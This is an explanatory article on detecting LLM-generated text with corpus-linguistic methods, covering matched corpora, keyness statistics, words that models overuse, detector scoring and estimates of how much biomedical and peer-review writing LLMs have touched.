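# Detecting LLM-generated text with corpus linguistics: vocabulary, collocations, grammar and style

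## Comparing machine and human text with corpora

Corpus linguistics studies language by counting words, word combinations and grammatical constructions in large collections of text. Linguists were doing this long before language models existed, for instance to describe how academic prose differs from conversation. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have used the same method to study text from large language models (LLMs), systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They collect machine text and comparable human text, count the same features in both, and look for differences.

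People want to identify machine text for several reasons. Teachers worry about machine-written coursework. The statistician Alex Reinhart told Johndrow in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* that students who leave the writing to a model miss the practice of working out what their readers need. Scientific conference organizers worry about peer review. The company Pangram ran its AI detector on the reviews for the 2026 ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled 21% of them (15,899 reviews) fully AI-generated. Online shops and travel sites need to remove fake customer reviews. Concern about disinformation is one motive for work such as *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), which compares persuasive text written by models and by humans. Detection now matters in book publishing too, and The Week's *Pangram* (2026) describes authors altering their writing because of the detector.

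Counting linguistic features is only one way to detect machine text. Some detectors use token probabilities to measure how predictable each successive word is to a language model, since machine text tends to follow such predictions closely. Neural classifiers learn to distinguish machine from human text from many labelled examples, without anyone specifying which features to use. Watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to the word choices during generation, which someone with the key can test for later. Counting is appealing because a person can read the results and dispute them.

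### Basic terms

A corpus is a collection of texts selected by stated rules for counting and comparison. The counts describe only the texts those rules admit. A common rule for human corpora is a cut-off date. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) used only datasets from before ChatGPT's release to keep machine text out of their human samples.

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as news reports, conversation or academic articles. It depends on the purpose, the audience and whether the language is spoken or written. A text message and a journal article about the same illness differ in grammar whether a person or a machine wrote them, so if a comparison mixes registers, differences in situation can easily be mistaken for differences between people and machines.

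Each occurrence of a word in a text is a token, and each different word is a type. A lemma is the dictionary form that represents all the inflected forms of a word. "She writes what he wrote, and he writes well" has nine tokens, seven types (*he* and *writes* occur twice) and six lemmas, since *writes* and *wrote* both belong to *write*. Engineers, however, use "token" for the word pieces that a model reads and produces. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) equate 500 English words with about 670 of these pieces.

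To compare texts of unequal length, linguists divide a count by the length of the text and multiply by a round number. Twelve passives in 3,000 words, for example, give a normalised rate of 4 per 1,000 words. These rates are unstable in short texts. At an average of 4 per 1,000, a 100-word abstract will usually contain either no passives or one, which gives a rate of 0 or 10. Nieth and colleagues treat their grammatical features as stable from 400 tokens.

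The last distinction is between base models, which are trained only to continue text, and instruction-tuned models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. ChatGPT and its competitors run on instruction-tuned models, so almost all the machine text that worries teachers and editors comes from them.

### Two ways to build matched corpora

Researchers build matched corpora, in which each machine text has a human counterpart on the same subject. Without this matching, a comparison of chatbot answers with newspaper articles would mostly show differences between the two genres rather than between machine and human writing.

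In one method, the researcher keeps only the title, summary or essay question of a human text and asks a model to write a text to fit. Nieth and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for every text, describing the situation as well as the subject. A prompt for a conversation included details of the speakers and topics, and a prompt for a news story included its one-sentence summary. This method keeps the topic the same and, at least nominally, the register. It also resembles how people ask chatbots for essays.

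The other method is continuation. The researcher gives the model the first 500 words or so of a human text, asks it to continue, and compares the result with what the human author wrote next. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) built their parallel corpora this way for *Do LLMs write like humans?*, as did Milička and colleagues for AI-Brown, a machine counterpart to a corpus of British English. The opening passage fixes topic and register much more tightly than a title does, and it gives the model a sample of the author's style. Continuation also suits base models, which continue whatever text they are given. Nieth and colleagues had to exclude base models from their prompted experiment because they tend not to follow instructions.

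Milička and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tended to analyse or summarise a passage, or answer questions about it, unless they were asked to continue it. That request can also affect the wording of the output. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, one small Llama model used the word *continuation* at 52 times the human rate, partly because it sometimes introduced its output as "the continuation of the text".

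Nieth and colleagues object to continuation on other grounds. The opening passage already contains the patterns of the register, so the model can extend them without inferring from the situation how such a text should sound. This objection is fair if the aim is to test a model's grasp of register. For detection, providing the passage looks more like a strength, because a difference that remains after the model has been given 500 words of human text is probably hard to remove. However, that difference may be smaller than the one in an essay that a student gets from a one-line request.

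Both methods leave some variables uncontrolled, and under topic prompting the most obvious is length. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), human peer reviews averaged 155 words, while twelve LLMs averaged between 194 and 516. Longer texts repeat more words, so any measure that divides types by tokens will make their vocabulary look poorer even if nothing else differs. Researchers usually correct for this by cutting all texts to the same length. Nieth and colleagues cut each text at the first sentence end after 400 tokens, with a ceiling of 440.

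The writer's proficiency is harder to control for, because a title doesn't show how well the human author writes. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, surveyed 44 studies and found near-agreement that machine text has a less varied vocabulary than human text. The two exceptions they name, by Zindela and by Zhang and Crosthwaite, both used human essays by L2 writers, people writing in a language that is not their first. These exceptions may therefore reflect the choice of human writers more than the model. Asking the model to continue a human text gives it a sample of the author's level, but it may not keep writing at that level.

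The wording of the prompt can also affect the comparison. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites experiments in which trivial rephrasing changed model output, which raises the question of whether a reported difference in style comes from the model or from one particular prompt. Nieth and colleagues tested this for conversation by varying the order, tone and formality of their prompts. The distances between machine and human text changed, but the ranking of the models did not, and results from the different prompts correlated at 0.985 or higher. This is reassuring for one register and one overall measure, but it does not show whether single features are as stable, or whether the results would hold under larger changes of task. Two of the studies that Terčon and Dobrovoljc surveyed found that classifiers did notably worse when the model had rephrased an existing human text than when it had written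 from a title.

### Description, classification and estimation

Researchers can use matched corpora for three tasks that people often confuse. The first is description, which means finding how machine texts differ from human texts on average. The second is classification, which means deciding whether a machine wrote a particular text. The third is estimating what share of a collection is machine-written, which doesn't require classifying any individual text.

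Human texts also differ from one another, so differences between machine and human text need to be compared with that variation. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures the gap between a human passage and a machine continuation relative to the variation between two consecutive passages of human text. Nieth and colleagues instead measured the distance between random samples of human texts and checked whether the machine sample was farther from the human texts than those samples were from one another.

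A clear average difference between human and machine text may not be enough to classify a single text. In an invented example, human essays average 20 nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as *development*) per 1,000 words and machine essays average 26. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. With 1,000 essays in each group, the difference is about 17 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a rate of 24 is only about 1.1 times as common among machine essays as among human ones, so it is very weak evidence of who wrote an essay. A cutoff halfway between the averages, at 23, would misclassify about 35% of the essays in each group. Collecting more essays would make the estimated averages more precise but would not help classify a single essay.

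Using more features reduces the error. Ten features that each separated the groups equally well and varied independently would bring it down to about 12%. The gain is smaller in practice because real features overlap (someone who uses many nominalisations will also use longer words), but it is still the reason researchers count dozens of features at once.

### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 essays, of which a machine wrote 200. The figures are again invented.

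| | Flagged as machine | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Human-written | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector classifies correctly (880 of 1,000, or 88%). The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it labels machine-written (80 of 800, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written (160 of 240, or 67%), and recall is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags (160 of 200, or 80%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or twice their product divided by their sum (0.73 here), so it is high only when both are high.

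Accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger than the other. A detector that labelled every essay human would be 80% accurate on this collection. Now suppose a machine wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays and the detector in the table kept its error rates. It would catch 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag 98 human essays. Its accuracy would rise to about 90%, but six in seven of its flags would be wrong. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) discusses what a tool's "accuracy" means for its result on a single text. It was written after a writer alleged that the winning story of the 2026 Caine Prize came from an LLM.

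Accuracy also depends on which sources a classifier has to tell apart. When Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among seven sources, one human and six LLMs, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. It labelled only 4.2% of the machine texts as human but 9.8% of the human texts as machine-generated, a false positive rate that would be hard to defend in a disciplinary hearing.

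Many detectors produce a score and leave the user to choose the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The invented nominalisation rates would give about 0.70. Real data can give lower values. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) lists many linguistic differences between human and LLM-modified scientific writing, yet the regression model behind them reached an AUROC of only 0.65 on the study's original dataset. Even a detector with a good AUROC may not be usable, because the measure averages over thresholds that no teacher would accept and can hide poor performance at very low false positive rates.

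The table also shows why estimating how many texts are machine-written is a separate task from classifying each one. The detector flagged 240 essays, although the collection contained 200 machine essays. Someone who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this. A purely human collection would produce 100 flags, and each machine essay that replaces a human one adds 0.7 of a flag on average, so the 140 extra flags point to 200 machine essays. The correction doesn't identify which essays those are. Pangram's figure for the ICLR reviews is a sum of individual verdicts, so it depends directly on the detector's false positive rate. The company ran the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT, as a control.

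### What the literature covers

The survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc is a good guide to which languages the existing findings cover. They searched Google Scholar and ResearchGate by keyword, and one of them judged which papers were relevant, so the list is broad but not exhaustive. Of its 44 studies, 40 cover English, followed by Japanese and Chinese with two each.

The choice of models is nearly as narrow. GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT for a long time, appears in 25 studies, and only 15 studies draw on more than one model family. This matters because models write differently. In one surveyed study, Herbold and colleagues found that human essays had a more varied vocabulary than GPT-3.5's but a less varied one than GPT-4's, so a conclusion about the vocabulary of "AI text" based on either model alone would have been wrong about the other.

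Scientific writing is the most common genre, with 14 studies, followed by news and essays with 10 each. Conversation, email and other everyday writing get much less attention, probably because such texts are harder to collect. Terčon and Dobrovoljc found only one study, by Sardinha, that compared genres extensively. The studies are weakest in how they handle prompting. Nine used more than one prompt, but none of these aimed to compare the language that different prompts produced. Three studies did not report their prompts.

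The surveyed studies contradict one another on word length, sentence length, sentiment and the frequency of several grammatical structures. Some of these conflicts may reflect real differences between models or genres. But model, genre and prompt usually change together between studies, so the survey alone is not enough to separate their effects.

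## Words that language models overuse

The best-known signs of machine text are single words, above all *delve*, that chatbots use much more often than people do. Linguists look for them by calculating the keyness of every word, which shows how much more frequent it is in a machine corpus than in a human one and whether chance could explain the difference. Different ways of ranking the words by keyness can produce very different lists of "AI words" from the same texts.

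### Measuring keyness

Suppose a word occurs 40 times in a million words of machine text and 4 times in a million words of human text. Call these counts a and b, and the sizes of the two corpora c and d. If machines and people used the word equally often, we would expect its 44 occurrences to split in proportion to corpus size, with 22 in each. In general, the expected counts are E1 = c(a + b)/(c + d) for the machine corpus and E2 = d(a + b)/(c + d) for the human one.

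Log-likelihood measures how far the actual counts are from the expected ones. The version below is from Rayson and Garside, as given by Hardy (2004) in *variant log likelihood calculations*. The formulas for %DIFF and the odds ratio are in *common statistics used in corpus linguistics*, a reference sheet connected with the corpus program AntConc.

| Measure | Formula | 40 against 4 |
|---|---|---|
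| Log-likelihood | 2 × [a ln(a/E1) + b ln(b/E2)] | 34.2 |
| Log ratio | log2 of (a/c) ÷ (b/d) | 3.32 |
| %DIFF | 100 × (a/c − b/d) ÷ (b/d) | 900 |
| Log odds ratio, with 0.5 added to each cell | ln of [(a + 0.5)(d − b + 0.5)] ÷ [(b + 0.5)(c − a + 0.5)] | 2.20 |

Log-likelihood measures the strength of the evidence for a difference. By chance alone, a value above 3.84 would occur one time in 20, and a value of 34.2 or more about five times in a billion. The other three measures give the size of the difference. Each extra point of log ratio doubles the ratio, so 3 means eight times as common and 3.32 means ten times. %DIFF expresses the same ratio as a percentage increase. The odds ratio is nearly equal to the ratio of the rates unless the word is very common. Its logarithm is lower than the log ratio here because the formula uses natural logarithms and because the added 0.5 reduces the ratio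 from 10 to 9.

A study needs to report both the strength of the evidence for a difference and the size of the difference. In *Log Ratio*, published by CASS, a corpus research centre at Lancaster University, the linguist Andrew Hardie explains that sorting by log-likelihood ranks the words with the most evidence of a difference first, even when the difference is small. If *the* occurred 61,000 times in one million-word corpus and 59,000 times in another, the log-likelihood would be 33.3, although the difference is only 3.4%. A word that occurred 40 times in one corpus and 4 times in the other would have almost the same log-likelihood.

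A ratio alone has the opposite problem, because it doesn't reflect the amount of evidence. Ten occurrences against one give the same log ratio as 40 against 4 (3.32), but a log-likelihood of only 8.5. That would be convincing for a word chosen in advance, but a keyword search runs many thousands of tests (McEnery and Hardie 2012). In a search of 20,000 words, about 1,000 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Correcting for this raises the threshold to about 22, so 10 against 1 no longer passes, although 40 against 4 does. The program WordSmith calculates both measures, according to its manual page *How Key Words are calculated*.

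When a word never occurs in the human corpus, dividing by zero makes its ratio infinite, so the counts have to be adjusted. If a word occurs 5 times in the machine corpus and never in the human one, adding 0.5 to both counts gives a ratio of 11, or a log ratio of about 3.5. In *%DIF Formula in AntConc (Developmental version)*, Coimbra Gomes (2020) defends the much smaller constant that Gabrielatos and Marchi use, 0.000000000000000001, because 0.5 is as close to one as it is to zero. Replacing the zero with that constant gives a log ratio of 62, far above that of any word that occurs in the human corpus. Anthony (2022), AntConc's developer, objects in *Effect size measures for Keyword analysis* that this ranks extreme outliers too high. The objection seems right for AI vocabulary, since the top of the list would fill up with names and technical terms that happened to occur only in the machine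 texts.

### Tapestries, and where they turn up

Reinhart and colleagues ranked words in their corpus of continuations by the ratio of model to human use. GPT-4o used *camaraderie* 162 times as often as the human writers, *tapestry* 155 times, *intricate* 119 times and *underscore* 107 times. GPT-4o Mini's list is similar, with *camaraderie* at 171 times the human rate and *palpable* at 145. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 models also overused *camaraderie* and *palpable*, though less heavily. Their top word was *unease*, at 63 times the human rate in the larger model and 101 times in the smaller. The models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did.

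A word can have a high ratio and still be rare, so it helps to know how many texts contain it. *Tapestry* appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's passages and *amidst* in 27%. If the human writers who used *tapestry* repeated it about as often as GPT-4o did, roughly one human passage in 700 contained it. Finding the word in a passage from this corpus would be strong evidence for GPT-4o over a human author, but 77% of GPT-4o's passages don't contain it.

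That estimate is also an average over fiction, news, academic writing, blogs, speech and scripts, and it could be badly wrong for any one of them. People also write *palpable* and *tapestry*, especially in literary fiction. Reinhart and colleagues find it odd that the models use such words in news reports, academic articles and television scripts, where human writers mostly don't. Such a word is therefore much weaker evidence of LLM-generated text in a short story than in a news report. An editor who checked fiction submissions against a list compiled from mixed genres would risk accusing people who write in a literary style.

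Some high ratios have nothing to do with style. Llama 3 8B, a base model, used *Deborah* 52 times as often as people did, largely because one document repeated the name 308 times. Log-likelihood doesn't correct for this, because it treats each repetition as independent evidence. Counting the texts that contain a word works better, provided the texts are equally long.

In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) used 42,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, taken from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. They gave the first half of each abstract to six families of open models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and had the models write a second half. They then took a 50-token window from each human and model text and recorded only whether a word occurred in it. For each word, they subtracted the share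 of human windows containing it from the share of model windows containing it.

The resulting list for the instruction-tuned models is very different from GPT-4o's. *These*, *to* and *suggest* come first, and *finding*, *furthermore*, *additionally* and *crucial* appear further down. The difference is due partly to genre and partly to the measure. Subtracting percentages favours common words. A rise from 10% to 20% of windows counts for ten points, while a hundredfold rise from 0.01% to 1% counts for about one. Juzek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using ratios to catch rare words whose use rises sharply.

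Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, also used ratios, but on news. GPT-4.1 mini completed up to 100,000 half-sentences in each language. In English, *emphasize* occurred in 5,180 of the model's 12-token windows and 16 of the human ones, while *revolutionize* occurred in 59 of the model's and none of the human ones. Verbs with a meaning like *emphasize* were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. The top English word was *additionally*, which occurred in 421 of the model's windows and none of the human ones, but this may partly reflect the study's design. *Additionally* usually opens a sentence, and the model could finish its sentence and begin another, whereas the human text was only the second half of a sentence.

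### Where the overuse comes from

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts for words that had become significantly more frequent between 2020 and 2024. They removed words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as *omicron*, which left 50. They then had GPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and found that it overused 21 of the 50 words. *Delves*, the most notorious, occurred 183 times per million words in GPT-3.5's abstracts and 0.3 times in PubMed's. The study's weak point is that they removed words by hand, so they never tested any whose rise they thought they could explain.

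The 21 words were much rarer in preprint abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in GPT-3.5's output, so the original training data probably doesn't explain their overuse. A popular theory was that *delve* came from the English of people in countries such as Nigeria who rated chatbot answers. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in the International Corpus of English. But that corpus has only about a million words for most varieties of English. At its rate in news and on Wikipedia, *delve* would appear only once or twice in a sample of that size, so the theory is still largely untested.

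Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version gives better evidence. Developers usually make the instruction-tuned version by training the base model on example conversations and then on human preferences. In the second stage, people choose between answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they chose. In Reinhart and colleagues' table, the words that the Llama base models overuse most are mainly names and miscellaneous words such as *bananas* and *paperback*, and do not include *tapestry* or *palpable*.

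*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares how the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued the same 9,853 abstracts. The tuned version used *nuanced* 51 times per million words and *underscore* 125 times, compared with 0.6 and 4.3 for the base version. Of the 814 words that the tuned version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also significantly more frequent in its output than in the human abstracts. At least one of these words, *radar*, reflects topic rather than style, because several abstracts were about radar and only the tuned version stayed on topic.

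This places most of the overuse after the base stage, but it doesn't show that human preferences caused it. To test whether they did, Juzek and Ward ran two experiments. In the first, 201 people in India chose between abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written with and without the 21 words. They showed no significant preference overall, but tended to prefer the other version when *delve* appeared in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward concede that forcing the model to include particular words probably made those abstracts worse.

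The second experiment avoided this problem. Llama wrote hundreds of versions of each abstract without being told which words to use, and the researchers paired versions containing many of the words that tuning had boosted with versions containing few. They left out versions with any of the original 21 words, so the experiment didn't directly test *delve*. The researchers recruited 400 participants from Africa and Southeast Asia (about 90% from Africa) because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded 47%, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants chose the version with more of the boosted words 52.4% of the time. When that version contained *nuanced*, they chose it only 46.6% of the time, possibly because they had learned to distrust the word.

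A preference of 52.4% is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the headline result suggests. That result comes from a chi-square test (p < 0.01) that treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, and estimated the preference at 0.524, with a standard error of about 0.016. Their p-value for this estimate compares it with zero, but no preference would mean 0.5. The estimate is 1.5 standard errors from 0.5, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. Even if the preference is real, the words might not be the cause, since versions with more of them may differ in other ways too. Human preference is still a plausible cause of the overuse, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

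Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, used the PubMed continuations from the six model families to separate what tuning adds from what the base model already does. H, B and I are the shares of human, base and instruction-tuned windows that contain a word. The word's score is the smaller of I − H and I − B, minus any amount by which B exceeds H. If the shares are 10%, 12% and 20%, the score is 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. When B exceeds H, the formula deducts the difference twice, so it tends to understate the effect of tuning.

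*Furthermore*, *additionally*, *highlight* and *crucial* still score highly. *Suggest* drops out of the top 20, because the base models overuse it about as much as the tuned ones. Base models also overuse *result*, *also* and *be*. Juzek and colleagues found that over all words, the tuned version was closer to human usage in five of the six families, but for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs alone, the base version was closer in four. Base models therefore lack most of the well-known AI vocabulary but still don't match human word use in general. Part of the mismatch may arise because every model always chose its most likely next word, which could favour common words.

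Ming and colleagues also looked up the origins of the content words in Wiktionary. English has many Romance words, which come from French and Latin (such as *enhance*), alongside its older Germanic stock. With few exceptions, tuning increased the share of Romance words in every word class and model family. Llama 3.1's nouns and adverbs became more Romance, but it used fewer of them, so its total share fell.

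The researchers suggest that tuning may favour a "language of prestige". A simpler explanation is that the tuned models write more formally and abstractly, and English takes much of its formal vocabulary from French and Latin. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, or between the effects of training on example conversations and training on preferences. It also covers only biomedical abstracts and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Its chi-square tests add little, because with about two million tokens per model even a slight shift would be statistically significant.

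### Checking single essays against a word list

GPTZero, which sells an AI detector to teachers and others, began publishing an "AI Vocabulary" in October 2024. The vocabulary lists words and phrases, with an estimate of how many times more often each appears in AI text than in human text. Schmalz and Tack (2025), in *Can GPTZero's AI Vocabulary Distinguish Between LLM-Generated and Student-Written Essays?*, merged the lists published up to March 2025 into 245 entries. They tested these entries on 1,000 essays by students, 1,000 by ChatGPT and 1,000 by Claude, all written for the same assignments.

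Their classifiers were naive Bayes models, which add up the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. One set of classifiers used only GPTZero's entries as features, and the other used every word in the essays. The results below are for classifiers that counted how often each feature occurred. The last column was calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Features | AI essays by | Accuracy | AI essays caught | Student essays wrongly flagged |
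|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero's 245 entries | ChatGPT | 72.9% | 52.7% | 6.9% |
| GPTZero's 245 entries | Claude | 51.8% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| Every word | ChatGPT | 91.2% | 87.7% | 5.4% |
| Every word | Claude | 96.4% | 95.1% | 2.3% |

Recording only whether each entry was present raised the list's accuracy on ChatGPT's essays to 75.5%, its best result, but the list then misclassified about 8% of student essays as LLM-generated. On Claude's essays, the list was barely better than chance. The classifier with access to every word recognised Claude's essays more easily than ChatGPT's, so the list was missing the words that distinguish Claude's essays from the students'.

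Most of the entries were also too rare to help, as only 98 of the 245 appeared anywhere in the 3,000 essays. *Left an indelible mark*, one of the highest-ranked phrases, occurred nine times. *Fostering*, which came last in the combined ranking, occurred 236 times in ChatGPT's essays and was among the best at separating them from the students' work. GPTZero ranks its entries by ratio, which doesn't measure how many essays a phrase appears in. Several high-ranking phrases, such as *study aims to explore*, are also more typical of research abstracts than of student essays.

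The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPTZero. The essays came from older versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and the company compiled its lists later. The classifier that used every word also had an advantage because its vocabulary came from these same essays. But a teacher with a published list is in much the same position as the weaker classifier, and probably doesn't know which model a student used.

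### Words that have faded and words that have appeared

Any fixed list also goes out of date. In the 2024 study of *delve*, Juzek and Ward repeated their comparison with GPT-4o mini, using the same summaries. The table gives rates per million words for some of their 21 words, and the PubMed rates are averages over all years.

| Word | PubMed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.3 | 183 | 23 |
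| showcases | 1.1 | 29 | 4 |
| boasts | 0.2 | 5 | 0.6 |
| intricate | 6 | 163 | 316 |
| emphasizing | 10 | 138 | 368 |
| garnered | 3 | 21 | 173 |
| underscores | 5 | 60 | 1,049 |
| underscore | 8 | 18 | 1,365 |

*Delves* fell to an eighth of its former rate, although it remained far more common than in human abstracts. *Underscore* rose from about twice the PubMed rate to more than 170 times that rate. The fall of *boasts* is less certain because the rates correspond to eight occurrences and one. Juzek and Ward mention as possible reasons deliberate intervention, raters' reactions to the overuse, and their own method, in which GPT-4o mini worked from summaries written by GPT-3.5. The rise of *underscore*, at least, doesn't depend on those summaries, because Reinhart and colleagues found the word at 107 times the human rate in GPT-4o, with other prompts and in other genres.

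In the 2026 studies, some of the words that models overuse have changed and others have persisted. Juzek, reviewing earlier work, notes that the most conspicuous markers may decline once the public notices them, while other words that models favour keep rising. In his own news data from GPT-4.1 mini, the ten most overused English words include *emphasize*, *revitalize*, *streamline* and *firsthand*, but not *delve* or *tapestry*. The change of genre could explain some of the difference from earlier findings.

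Open models have kept more of the older vocabulary. Juzek and colleagues compared the words overused by their six model families, in versions from 2024 and 2025, with published lists. The overused words included all 32 on a list by Galpin and colleagues and 240 of the 291 on a list by Kobak and colleagues. These matches are weak evidence of how strongly the models overuse each word. None of the models is more recent than mid-2025, so the lists can't show which words the chatbots of late 2026 overuse.

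## Estimating how much of a collection is machine-written

A marker word can show how much of a large collection LLMs wrote, even if it is nearly useless for judging one text. Suppose a word appears in 0.5% of human abstracts, 10% of machine abstracts and 2.4% of the abstracts in some journal. If α is the machine-written share of the journal, then 0.5(1 − α) + 10α = 2.4, so α = 1.9/9.5 = 0.20. This is the earlier correction for a detector's error rates, applied to a single word with 10% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate.

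This detector is too inaccurate to classify single abstracts. It misses nine in ten machine-written abstracts, and people wrote one in six of those it flags. But its estimate of α is precise for a large collection, with a standard error of only about half a percentage point for 100,000 abstracts, compared with 16 points for 100.

Chance therefore matters little in a large collection. The main uncertainty comes from the two rates, since nobody can directly observe how often authors would have used the word without LLMs or how often it appears in the output of the LLMs they actually used. Calculating the surplus of 1.9 points (2.4 − 0.5) requires only the human rate. If nothing except LLMs raised the word's use, the surplus is a lower bound on the share of abstracts they handled, because they must have handled at least 1.9% to produce it. The estimate of 0.20 for α also requires the machine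 rate. If that rate were 5%, α would be 0.42, and if it were 20%, α would be 0.10.

### Surplus words in PubMed

During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists estimated excess deaths by comparing the actual number of deaths with a projection from earlier years. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to word frequencies in 15.1 million English PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024.

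For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. They then projected the 2024 share from 2021 and 2022, skipping 2023 because LLMs might already have affected it. The projection is p2022 + 2 × max(p2022 − p2021, 0). A word found in 0.44% of abstracts in 2021 and 0.46% in 2022 has a projected share of 0.50% in 2024. If a word was becoming rarer, the formula keeps its projected share at the 2022 level, which makes the surplus smaller.

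In 2024, *potential* exceeded its projected frequency by 5.2 percentage points, *findings* by 4.1 and *crucial* by 3.7. *Delves* appeared 28 times as often as projected, but it is so rare that the increase in percentage points was small.

New research topics also produce surplus words, so the researchers sorted all 900 surplus words from 2013 to 2024 by hand into content words and style words, without seeing which year each came from. During the pandemic, nearly all the surplus words were content words, such as *remdesivir*. In 2024, 379 of the 454 were style words. Ordinary drift in usage is probably too small to explain this, since no word had a surplus above one point in any year from 2013 to 2019.

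Different abstracts contain different marker words, so Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rare words had a surplus of 13.6 percentage points, and a group of ten common words, including *across*, *insights* and *within*, had a surplus of 13.4. Averaging the two gives their published result that LLMs processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. They adjusted the common group by hand to make its surplus as large as possible, but an automatic rule selected the rare words and gave nearly the same result. However, both surpluses depend on the same two-year projection, so their agreement doesn't show that the projection is accurate.

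The lower bound was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia, about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computational papers from China. Some of this variation may come from editing, since native English speakers may use LLMs just as much but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. Kobak and colleagues therefore suspect that the true overall share is closer to the highest of these figures.

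### Turning the lower bound into an estimate

A surplus can fall far short of the true share, α, because some LLM-assisted texts would have contained a marker word anyway. Suppose that α is 0.20 and that at least one word from a group appears in 60% of human abstracts and 99% of LLM-assisted ones. Then 67.8% of all abstracts will contain at least one of the words, a surplus of only 7.8 points. Dividing this surplus by the 40% of abstracts that would otherwise have had no marker gives 0.195, close to the true 0.20.

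*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applies this correction with the formula (q − p)/(1 − p), where q is the observed share and p is the projected human share. For example, *these* appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against a projection of 33%, so the bound is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. The formula assumes that every LLM-assisted text contains a marker. The researchers use large groups of words to make this nearly true, then treat the result as an estimate rather than a bound.

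They applied it to 1,194,287 full-text biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 in the PubMed Central archive. They estimated that an LLM had altered at least part of 77% of papers in 2025 and 89% in December of that year. For random 255-word passages from December 2025, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. Wang Fang (2026), in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, a Chinese news report on the study, quotes the researcher Andrew Gray's warning that such methods can't distinguish generated text from text that an LLM only polished.

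In a simulation with 100,000 texts, the formula estimated the true share to within two percentage points. But the human word rates were known in the simulation, and in practice the researchers have to extrapolate them from 2018–2022. A small error in that extrapolation can change the estimate considerably when most human papers already contain a marker. Among papers from the United Kingdom, the share with at least one marker rose from 91% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. If the share among human papers had stayed at 91%, the formula would give an estimate of 44%. If it had risen to 93%, the estimate would be 29%, close to the published 28%.

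More data won't remove this problem. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), an astronomy blog post, quotes a September 2026 study which found that over half of recent astronomy papers had LLM assistance. According to the study, the frequency words would have had without LLMs "stopped being observable in November 2022", so every estimate of this kind depends on a model of that frequency.

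### Fitting a mixture of human and machine text

In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) generated their own machine text to estimate the machine rate as well. They studied peer reviews from machine-learning conferences in four steps.

1. They collected human reviews from before ChatGPT and had an LLM write reviews using the conference's instructions to reviewers.
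2. For every adjective except technical terms, they calculated the share of human sentences and the share of machine sentences that contained it.
3. From these shares they calculated how probable any given sentence was as human text, P(x), and as machine text, Q(x). P(x) is the product of the human shares of all the adjectives in the sentence, multiplied by one minus the human share of every adjective that isn't in it. Q(x) uses the machine shares in the same way.
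4. They modelled the new reviews as (1 − α)P + αQ and chose the α that made the whole collection most probable. This is the value that maximises the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] over all sentences.

With a single word, the best α predicts the observed rate exactly, so the example above would again give 0.20. No single α fits the rates of hundreds of adjectives exactly, so the method picks the one that fits them best overall.

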